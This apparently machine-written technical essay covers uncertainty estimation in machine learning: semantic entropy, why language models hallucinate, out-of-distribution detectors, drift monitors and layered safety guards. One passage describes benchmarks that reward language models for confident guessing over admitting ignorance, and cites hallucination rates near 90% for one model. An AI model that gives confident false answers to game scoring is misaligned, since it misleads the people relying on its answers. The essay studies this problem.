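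People who defend uncertainty estimates can reply that a warning should flag likely errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, since an unfamiliar input that the system handles correctly needs no alarm. The sentence pairs based on image captions, for example, use the same three labels as BART's training data, so the model could answer many of them correctly, and flagging them all would waste people's time. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already separated error detection from the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and confidence did well at finding errors in their tests on photographs and digits.

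Li and colleagues accept part of this. They think many users would prefer a model that works on images from a new hospital to one that only flags them. They also note that designers try to make a network's output insensitive to harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position in the picture. The better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from the output whether such a change has occurred.

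The reply is convincing for covariate shift. But under semantic shift every answer is wrong, so failing to detect an unfamiliar input also means failing to detect an error. The AUROCs for error detection were also measured on test images from the training distribution, and Ovadia and colleagues give good reason to doubt that errors could be detected from confidence equally well after a shift.

### When a language model should decline to answer

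A language model can write "I don't know", so it has an acceptable output even for a question it cannot answer, unlike a model limited to a fixed list of classes. It is difficult to make the model give that output when it is needed and not otherwise.

One approach is to ask the same question several times. The wording will usually vary, so counting different strings of text would exaggerate the uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a measure that attracted wide attention in 2024, instead groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. If a share $P(C_k)$ of the answers falls in group $C_k$, a simple form of the measure is

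$$SE = -\sum_k P(C_k)\log_2 P(C_k)$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this would work. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Because each date has a different meaning, the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples.

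Semantic entropy has the same weakness as an ensemble because it measures disagreement. When the same model counted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" ten times, it always answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. A model that answered 3 every time would have an entropy of zero. In Pandey and colleagues' tests of Apple's small model, withholding answers when samples disagreed worked well because wrong answers happened to vary more than right ones, but this method would not catch a mistake that the model had learned to make consistently.

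An approach that takes less work is to use the model's own probabilities or ask it to state its confidence. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, when it had only learned to predict text, but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D, and the percentage that a model writes in a sentence may be quite different.

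The first of two steps in Kalai and colleagues' explanation of false answers concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to learn each one from the training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in that data estimates how much is missing altogether. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, then after the first stage of training a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This mathematical bound applies even if the training text contains no errors. But it assumes that the model closely imitates the distribution of that text, and later training could teach the model to decline to answer.

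The second step explains why later training often fails to do so. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, which is better than zero however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

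Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the same model should answer. Kang and colleagues' reward-predicting image network declined on the same principle.

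A later version of the argument appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument accounts well for models that guess when they have some internal sign of doubt. But the rule for declining takes $p$, the model's confidence in its answer, as given. A model that is 99% confident in a false answer will therefore give it under any confidence target below 0.99. Better scoring removes an incentive to guess when uncertain, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

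Some evidence suggests that training can improve a model's uncertainty estimates on subjects outside its training examples. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that was trained to state its confidence using only mathematics problems, then tested on obscure factual questions. It got very few right, but its calibration improved considerably and rivaled that of much stronger models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge. This one result supports that conclusion only in part, since a model that knows almost nothing about a subject can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence on every answer. However, the paper also reports competitive results on a measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which a uniform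 reduction would not improve.

Directly rewarding models for admitting ignorance also works, within limits. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controls the balance between more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

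Current models differ greatly in how they balance answering against declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall, without search tools, in which a wrong guess scores lower than declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so a model can have both a high rate of correct answers and a high hallucination rate. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got a record 57% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Out of 100 questions, that means about 57 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 5 refusals.

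*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If it got exactly 45% right, it would have given about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined about 53. The two versions of the test may differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The result supports the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain.

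The test measures whether a model recognizes that it does not know a fact, such as an obscure date. Noticing that a familiar-looking problem needs an unfamiliar method is a different ability. The question about the letters in "DEEPSEEK" is a simple example of such a problem, since it looks easy and involves no obscure fact. A low hallucination rate on factual recall is therefore only weak evidence that a model would decline to answer when its training had taught it the wrong rule.

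## Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be confident about the burning pipeline because its probabilities only compare the classes it has. An out-of-distribution detector can instead score how much an image differs from the training images, and flag it when the score passes a threshold.

### Distance from the training images

Pixels are a poor basis for the comparison, since moving an object slightly changes many of them. Detectors of this kind usually compare features, the numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for each image. One of the best known comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They treat the training images of each class as a cloud of points, with the class average $\mu_c$ at its center. All the clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix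 $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image's features $f(x)$ to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose the satellite network has only two features, one for the heat of a bright streak and one for its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average plume. In the training images hotter plumes are usually longer, with a correlation of 0.8:

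$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A streak one unit hotter and one unit longer than average has a squared distance of 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1. For a streak one unit hotter and one unit shorter, it is 3.6/0.36, or 10. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the center, but the second breaks the pattern in the training data. If no other class is closer, a threshold of 6 would flag only the second.

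In an early test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the highest softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Their full method, which combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image before scoring it, detected 96%.

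The method has been less consistent on larger photographs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives these AUROCs for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet:

| Score | Textures | Nature photographs | Average of three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Energy score | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

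The energy score uses the overall size of a network's raw scores, which softmax discards.

A distance-based detector can recognize an unfamiliar input only if the network's features distinguish it from familiar ones. Li and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs with a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped, and the detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

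A better distance measure might have helped, so Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contained by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes, even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds. With the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is slightly too strong, since a classifier that was not limited to a flat boundary might do better. Still, theirs had labeled examples of the unfamiliar images, which ordinary detectors lack because developers cannot collect examples of inputs they have not foreseen.

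Features unrelated to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images also add noise to the distance. When the researchers used both kinds of image to choose the most informative combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what they need to detect. Adding the classifier's confidence to the distance improved detection of textures but gave no clear advantage on two other collections.

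### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and a detector can flag inputs with low probability. This seems closer to the right question than a classifier's confidence. But the odds that an input is unfamiliar also depend on the unfamiliar source:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

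The density model estimates only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, and improving that estimate can make detection worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar readings that follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar readings that follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model is also a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its developers can choose only its center.

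A density model centered on 0 describes the familiar readings perfectly. A detector based on it flags readings far from 0 in either direction, so a familiar reading of −2 looks as suspicious as a reading of 2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. If the center is moved far to the left, the model fits the familiar readings very poorly, but its density now falls steadily from left to right, so higher readings always count as more unfamiliar. The AUROC rises to 0.92. No detector can do better, because the ratio of the true unfamiliar density to the true familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which also rises steadily with $x$.

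The inaccurate model does better only because the unfamiliar readings lie on the right. If they were centered on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the accurate model would still score 0.86. An accurate model is therefore safer for someone who doesn't know where the unfamiliar inputs will be, though it may not be the best detector for any particular kind of input.

The same conflict appears with real images. The Mahalanobis distance is in effect a density model of a network's features, with one bell-shaped distribution per class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that did not reflect how the features vary, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar objects better. They also tested a diffusion model (the type behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet. It detected nature photographs as unfamiliar reasonably well but failed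 badly on textures. Although it had never trained on textures, it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, so its error on them was no higher than on familiar images.

The difficulty arises partly because a familiar input can have low probability. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided evenly among 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will find each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed, though both animals are familiar. Density also depends on how people record the data. Storing the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness can change which of two images has the lower density, but it does not change the ratio in the formula above.

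An input can be unusual even when it is highly probable. If 10,000 numbers each follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the single most probable combination is all zeros, but a real sample's distance from that point is almost always close to 100. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical, meaning that it resembles what the source usually produces. Someone still has to choose which property to check, because the all-zero input is extremely unusual in its distance from zero but ordinary in the average of its numbers, which is close to zero in real samples too.

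### Training on unfamiliar examples

Developers can also collect some unfamiliar images and use them in training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the outliers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the outliers. The satellite network's developers might include volcanoes and city lights as outliers and train the network to output one third for each class on these inputs.

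Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits looked so unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object shown in a different style or with added damage, such as noise and blur. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly. With a new sensor that takes grainier pictures of the same plumes, such a network might perform worse than one with no outlier training.

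How much detection improves depends on which outliers the developers choose. *AOE* (2026) reports results for networks trained on 100 classes of small photographs. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs, but 0.767 on another collection of small photographs and 0.784 on pictures of places. Training outliers for this benchmark usually come from other shrunken ImageNet photographs, which would explain the nearly perfect result on Tiny ImageNet.

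A more direct remedy is to add an "unknown" class to the network's possible answers and train the network on the outliers, so that the pipeline at least has a correct label for them. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network in effect learned a class for cups, skyscrapers and similar things. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

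This works well when developers know which kinds of novelty to expect, because detection becomes an ordinary classification problem. After the false alarm at Thule, engineers knew that the moon returned radar echoes, so they could design a device to reject them. Similarly, satellite developers who know about gas fires can collect pictures of them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes using large AI models to propose names for more possible outlier classes. Such a model might well suggest gas fires to developers who had not thought of them, but the detector would still depend on which classes were listed.

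### When detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, an algorithm cannot learn from familiar data alone how to detect anything else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC.

In their setting, an algorithm receives $n$ examples from the familiar source and must choose a detector from some family, such as all networks of a certain design. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, the detector's risk is

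$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its average error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its average error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if, as $n$ grows, some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest that any detector in the family could achieve. One guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the set.

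If the set contains every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial family of detectors. One reason is that a familiar and an unfamiliar source can produce the same input. The best decision then depends on how common the unfamiliar source is, which can't be learned from the training data.

Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the family of detectors can divide inputs in only a limited number of ways (technically, if it has a finite VC dimension) and its detectors can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet both conditions. Fang and colleagues show that for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but in the simplest case, with one familiar class, the family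 would also have to contain almost every possible way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar. No practical network could represent that many divisions.

The positive results hold only when the possible data are restricted. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, and the inputs lie within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each training distribution, a single detector can be almost as good as possible both on the familiar inputs and against every unfamiliar source that could accompany them. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that learns from familiar data alone and is guaranteed to become good against every possible kind of unfamiliar input, but they don't rule out good detectors for particular kinds.

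Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results were too pessimistic to explain why detectors often work in practice, so they relaxed the definition of learnability. Uniform learning requires that developers can calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough for any familiar source. Non-uniform learning lets that number depend on the source, as long as the algorithm eventually collects enough examples and stops.

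| What developers can assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one source changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
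| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose only the unfamiliar source produces the excluded number. An algorithm can't learn which number it is from familiar readings, however many it collects. If it flags every number it hasn't received before, it will flag almost all later familiar readings. If it accepts new numbers, it will accept the excluded one too. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without further assumptions, every algorithm has an expected error rate of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in some situations. If one input in ten is unfamiliar,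 that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

A simple algorithm works for the second row. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, a detector can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example and accept only inputs that fall inside one. It rejects every unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region. However, the developers must know $\tau$, and the number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method is also poorly suited to the burning pipeline, which may lie very close to a plume on any measure that the network has learned.

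### Benchmark results

Detectors do best on inputs far from the training data, as the theory suggests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The unfamiliar images ranged from objects similar to the ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

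The next largest factor, at 21%, was how well a particular detector suited a particular network. No detector was best for every network. Many performed at or near their best on the standard version of ResNet-50, on which researchers had probably developed them, but could become mediocre when the training method changed.

The comparison also shows that a score can detect unfamiliar images without detecting the network's errors on familiar ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of a network, had an average AUROC of 0.90 for unfamiliar images. It did equally well whether the network had classified the familiar images correctly or incorrectly. It scored 0.50, the same as guessing, at finding errors on familiar images. The highest softmax probability scored 0.85 at finding these errors, but its AUROC for unfamiliar images fell from 0.91 to 0.68 when the familiar images were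 ones the network had misclassified. A system that needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones may therefore need a separate score for each.

More accurate classifiers are not always better detectors. Across the 56 networks, detection improved as accuracy rose to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Li and colleagues, however, found that higher accuracy generally went with better detection among 54 models of various designs and sizes. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies did not separate the effect of training from the effects of a model's design and size.

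Pretraining on a large and varied collection helps because the network learns more features that might distinguish something new. However, some of the improvement occurs because the test images are not entirely new to the models. The best models in Li and colleagues' comparison had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which included the images that the test treated as unfamiliar.

A detector with a good benchmark score can still raise many false alarms. In the 2026 results for ResNet-50, one of the better detectors missed 34% of distant unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector would flag 66 unfamiliar images and 4,995 familiar ones in every 100,000, so about 1.3% of its alarms would be genuine.

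### Drift in a stream of inputs

Many images together can reveal a change that no single image would. Similarly, the temperature sensor that read one degree too high was hard to identify from one reading but easy from a hundred. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested ways to find such changes in images using two-sample tests, which measure whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain.

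One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares what share of each set lies below every possible value and takes the largest gap:

$$Z = \sup_z\, \big|F_{\text{train}}(z) - F_{\text{use}}(z)\big|$$

Suppose 20% of a classifier's confidence scores are below 0.8 on a large familiar set, compared with 45% on new images. If no other threshold gives a larger gap, $Z$ is 0.25. With 100 new images, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.13 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 10 new images, the limit rises to about 0.41, so the same gap doesn't raise an alarm.

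Rabanser and colleagues found that running a test like this on each of an ordinary classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. They simulated many kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, and measured how often the method detected them.

| New images available | Share of shifts detected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 79% |

Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones. Even with 10,000 images, the method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. It also detected a shift between the standard training and test images of a handwritten-digit collection, where people had assumed there was none. The sixes slanted differently in the two sets, which did not harm the classifier. Deciding whether a shift is harmful requires some correct labels, but the researchers found that labeling a few of the most unusual images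 could be enough.

A fixed test also needs a fixed number of images. If a system repeats the test every hour for years, false alarms will accumulate. Sequential monitors avoid this by combining the evidence as it arrives, an idea that *WATCH* (2025) traces at least to a test Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Recent monitors work like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. Each new input gets a score, and $p_t$ is the share of familiar scores that lie below it. Without a shift, $p_t$ averages one half. The gambler starts with capital $M_0 = 1$ and chooses a bet $\eta_t$ between −2 and 2 before each input:

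$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \eta_t\,(p_t - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the capital does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100. If a shift makes the scores consistently high, positive bets keep multiplying the capital.

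In practice, the monitor has to estimate $p_t$ from a limited set of familiar examples, and errors in that estimate can make an unfair bet look fair. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) subtracts a small amount from each bet to allow for these errors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a related monitor to models that screen for unsafe content, but checks its false-alarm rate only by experiment. At one setting, the monitor detected every shift for one type of model and between 57% and 77% of shifts for another. With a different setting, it could detect more of them, but more slowly.

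Some delay is unavoidable. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that if the change comes after $T$ normal inputs, where $T$ is large, the best achievable delay under this kind of guarantee is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each new input provides. For two bell curves of equal width, it is half the squared difference between their centers, measured in standard deviations. The faulty sensor reads one standard deviation too high, so $D$ is 0.5, and the delay after 10,000 normal readings is about 18 readings. If the sensor read only a tenth of a degree too high, the delay would be about 1,840 readings. Older monitors could take far longer, with a delay proportional to $T$ itself. In tests on simulated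 data and damaged photographs, the method of Liu and colleagues detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods when the shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs.

Users who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead choose a guarantee on the average number of inputs before one occurs. The delay then grows with the logarithm of that number. Accepting a false alarm every 1,000 inputs on average, instead of every million, would cut the sensor's delay from about 28 readings to 14.

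These monitors suit gradual or lasting changes, such as a deteriorating lens, but are too slow for a single critical decision. Each input can at most double the gambler's capital, so going from 1 to 100 takes at least seven inputs. The Soviet system reported five launches in 1983. If each had counted as one input, the monitor would not have raised an alarm even after the fifth. To raise an alarm after a single input, it would need a threshold of 2, which allows up to a 50% chance of a false alarm.

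### Learned conditions and stated ones

Rabanser and colleagues begin by contrasting well-designed software, which people hope will warn about unexpected inputs, with machine learning, which tends to fail silently. The Patriot and the temperature monitor show that software can be silent too. A more useful difference is the kind of condition each warning depends on.

A programmer who writes a range check that rejects readings above 5,000 degrees knows exactly which readings it will reject, whatever caused them. The exception on Ariane 5 depended only on the size of a number, so it was triggered even on a trajectory that the unit's specification had left out.

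A detector also has a stated threshold, but it applies to a quantity computed from learned features. Developers can set a rule to flag any image with a squared Mahalanobis distance above 6. They can't tell from the rule whether a picture of a burning pipeline will be flagged. They have to test such a picture, and success with volcanoes would provide little assurance about pipelines.

A learned detector may catch some images that aren't of a plume, a wildfire or a cloud without anyone having described them, whereas nobody has a practical way to write a rule that covers all such images. However, the detector's condition can change when the network changes. A programmer can retrain the classifier without changing the range check, but Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that a detector has to be tested again after every change in training.

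## What a system can do with a warning

Even a detector that passes every test prevents no harm unless its alarms lead to action. To count as a safety measure, a warning must come before the harm, and the detector must not fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Engineers also need to know how often the detector misses a problem, and the system needs a safe fallback that doesn't rely on the model.

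The weak link in a nuclear weapon, which melts before the safety barrier fails, comes close to meeting all these conditions. A detector attached to the satellite classifier is much further from meeting them.

| Condition | Weak link in a fire | Detector on the satellite classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before harm | Melts at a lower temperature than the barrier | Can flag an image before anyone acts on it, but needs many images to notice a gradual change |
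| Does not share the main system's fault | Heat that threatens the barrier also disables the weapon | Often calculates its score from the classifier's own features |
| Known miss rate | Engineers can measure the melting point in a furnace | Developers can measure it only for the unfamiliar images they have collected |
| Safe fallback | A weapon that cannot detonate | Depends on what the classifier's answers are for |

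A detector that uses the classifier's features may accept the burning pipeline for the same reason that the classifier misclassifies it as a plume. A detector also produces only a score, which a person or another component has to act on, whereas the weak link makes the weapon safe by melting.

### False alarms and missed inputs

Suppose the classifier processes a million images, and 1 in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Its detector flags 5% of the familiar images and misses 60% of the unfamiliar ones, slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues measured for the highest softmax probability. There are 100 unfamiliar images and 999,900 familiar ones, so the detector raises

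$$0.05 \times 999{,}900 \approx 50{,}000 \text{ false alarms} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.40 \times 100 = 40 \text{ true ones}$$

Only about one alarm in 1,250 is genuine, and 60 unfamiliar images go undetected. At one minute per alarm, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

Here is how the result changes with other detectors.

| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images missed | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
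|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 49,995 | 40 | 0.08% |
| 5% | 10% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching more unfamiliar images barely changes the last column, because familiar images outnumber them 9,999 to 1. For about half the alarms to be genuine, the detector can flag only about one familiar image in 10,000.

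Developers could reduce the original detector's false alarms by changing its threshold, but it would then miss more unfamiliar images. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of familiar images will catch about 4 of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

Developers can at least measure the false-alarm rate. Testing about 30,000 familiar images with no false alarms would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

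Whether 50,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. They may matter little if each only makes the satellite take a second picture, but if each one stops a car or wakes a general, people will soon switch the detector off or ignore it.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches another during use and can intervene. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

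$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input $x$ for which the network gives the right answer, $\Omega(x)$, and rejects all others. Which inputs it should accept depends on the particular network, so retraining the network changes what its monitor should reject.

This definition avoids arguments about where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution, but each of the network's answers was either right or wrong.

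They then simulated a perfect novelty detector to see how much it would help, which they could do because they knew which collection each test image came from. They ran 54 scenarios, pairing each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and testing every pairing on two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

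The 7% depends on how common unfamiliar images are in the test, and they may be far rarer in use. Suppose the satellite classifier gets 1% of familiar images wrong. Among the million images above, it would make about 10,000 errors on familiar images and at most 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch at most about 1% of its errors. The errors on unfamiliar images might still be the most dangerous, since nobody has planned for them.

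Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best ones for detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best for detecting errors. In a further experiment, they removed the training images that the network itself had misclassified, so that a monitor no longer treated them as examples of safe inputs. The share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

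Their argument is convincing as advice on testing monitors. They point out that error detection is easy to measure because researchers have labeled images, and they recommend including unfamiliar images in those tests. But the miss rate is still unknown for kinds of input that nobody has collected.

### Written limits and backup controllers

Engineers can also check the conditions in which the model is working. An operational design domain is the written list of conditions under which a system is meant to operate, such as highways in dry weather. Engineers may assure a system only for those conditions and require it to disengage outside them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the system must then reliably detect whether it is inside its domain.

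For the satellite classifier, the list could include the type of sensor and the permitted angles between the sun, the satellite and the ground. A short program could calculate the actual angles from the time and the satellite's orbit, without examining the image. If the Soviet designers had recorded the range of angles they had tested, such a check might have flagged the unusual alignment of September 1983, even though nobody knew it was dangerous. The check would not catch the burning pipeline, which can appear in an image from the right sensor at a permitted angle.

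Designers can also add a component that checks what the model is about to do, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. In their simplest example, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A learned system flies the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. Engineers can assure both conventional systems by ordinary methods. Like the weak link, the guard responds to one measurable quantity, whatever the reason the learned system went wrong.

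Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus has to recognize pedestrians and other vehicles if it shares the road, but it doesn't need sophisticated perception if it runs on an isolated track.

Nuclear power stations use several layers of control. An operating system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds safety limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is useful because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

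Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. A learned system drives, a second system that also uses learning vetoes risky actions, and a conventionally engineered backup brakes in an emergency. Suppose the first two layers leave the backup with one emergency every 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in one emergency out of 10,000. The rate of unprevented emergencies is then

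$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

Road experience shows how often the two learned layers leave an emergency to the backup, so nobody has to prove that the layers fail independently. But the backup's failure rate has to hold for the emergencies that reach it, and these may be unusually difficult.

### Guards that need learned perception

The aircraft's guard needs only the aircraft's position, but a car's guard needs information about what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the main difficulty. If the guard uses the same picture of the surroundings as the driving system, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from that picture, and the guard may allow the car to hit her even if its rules are provably correct.

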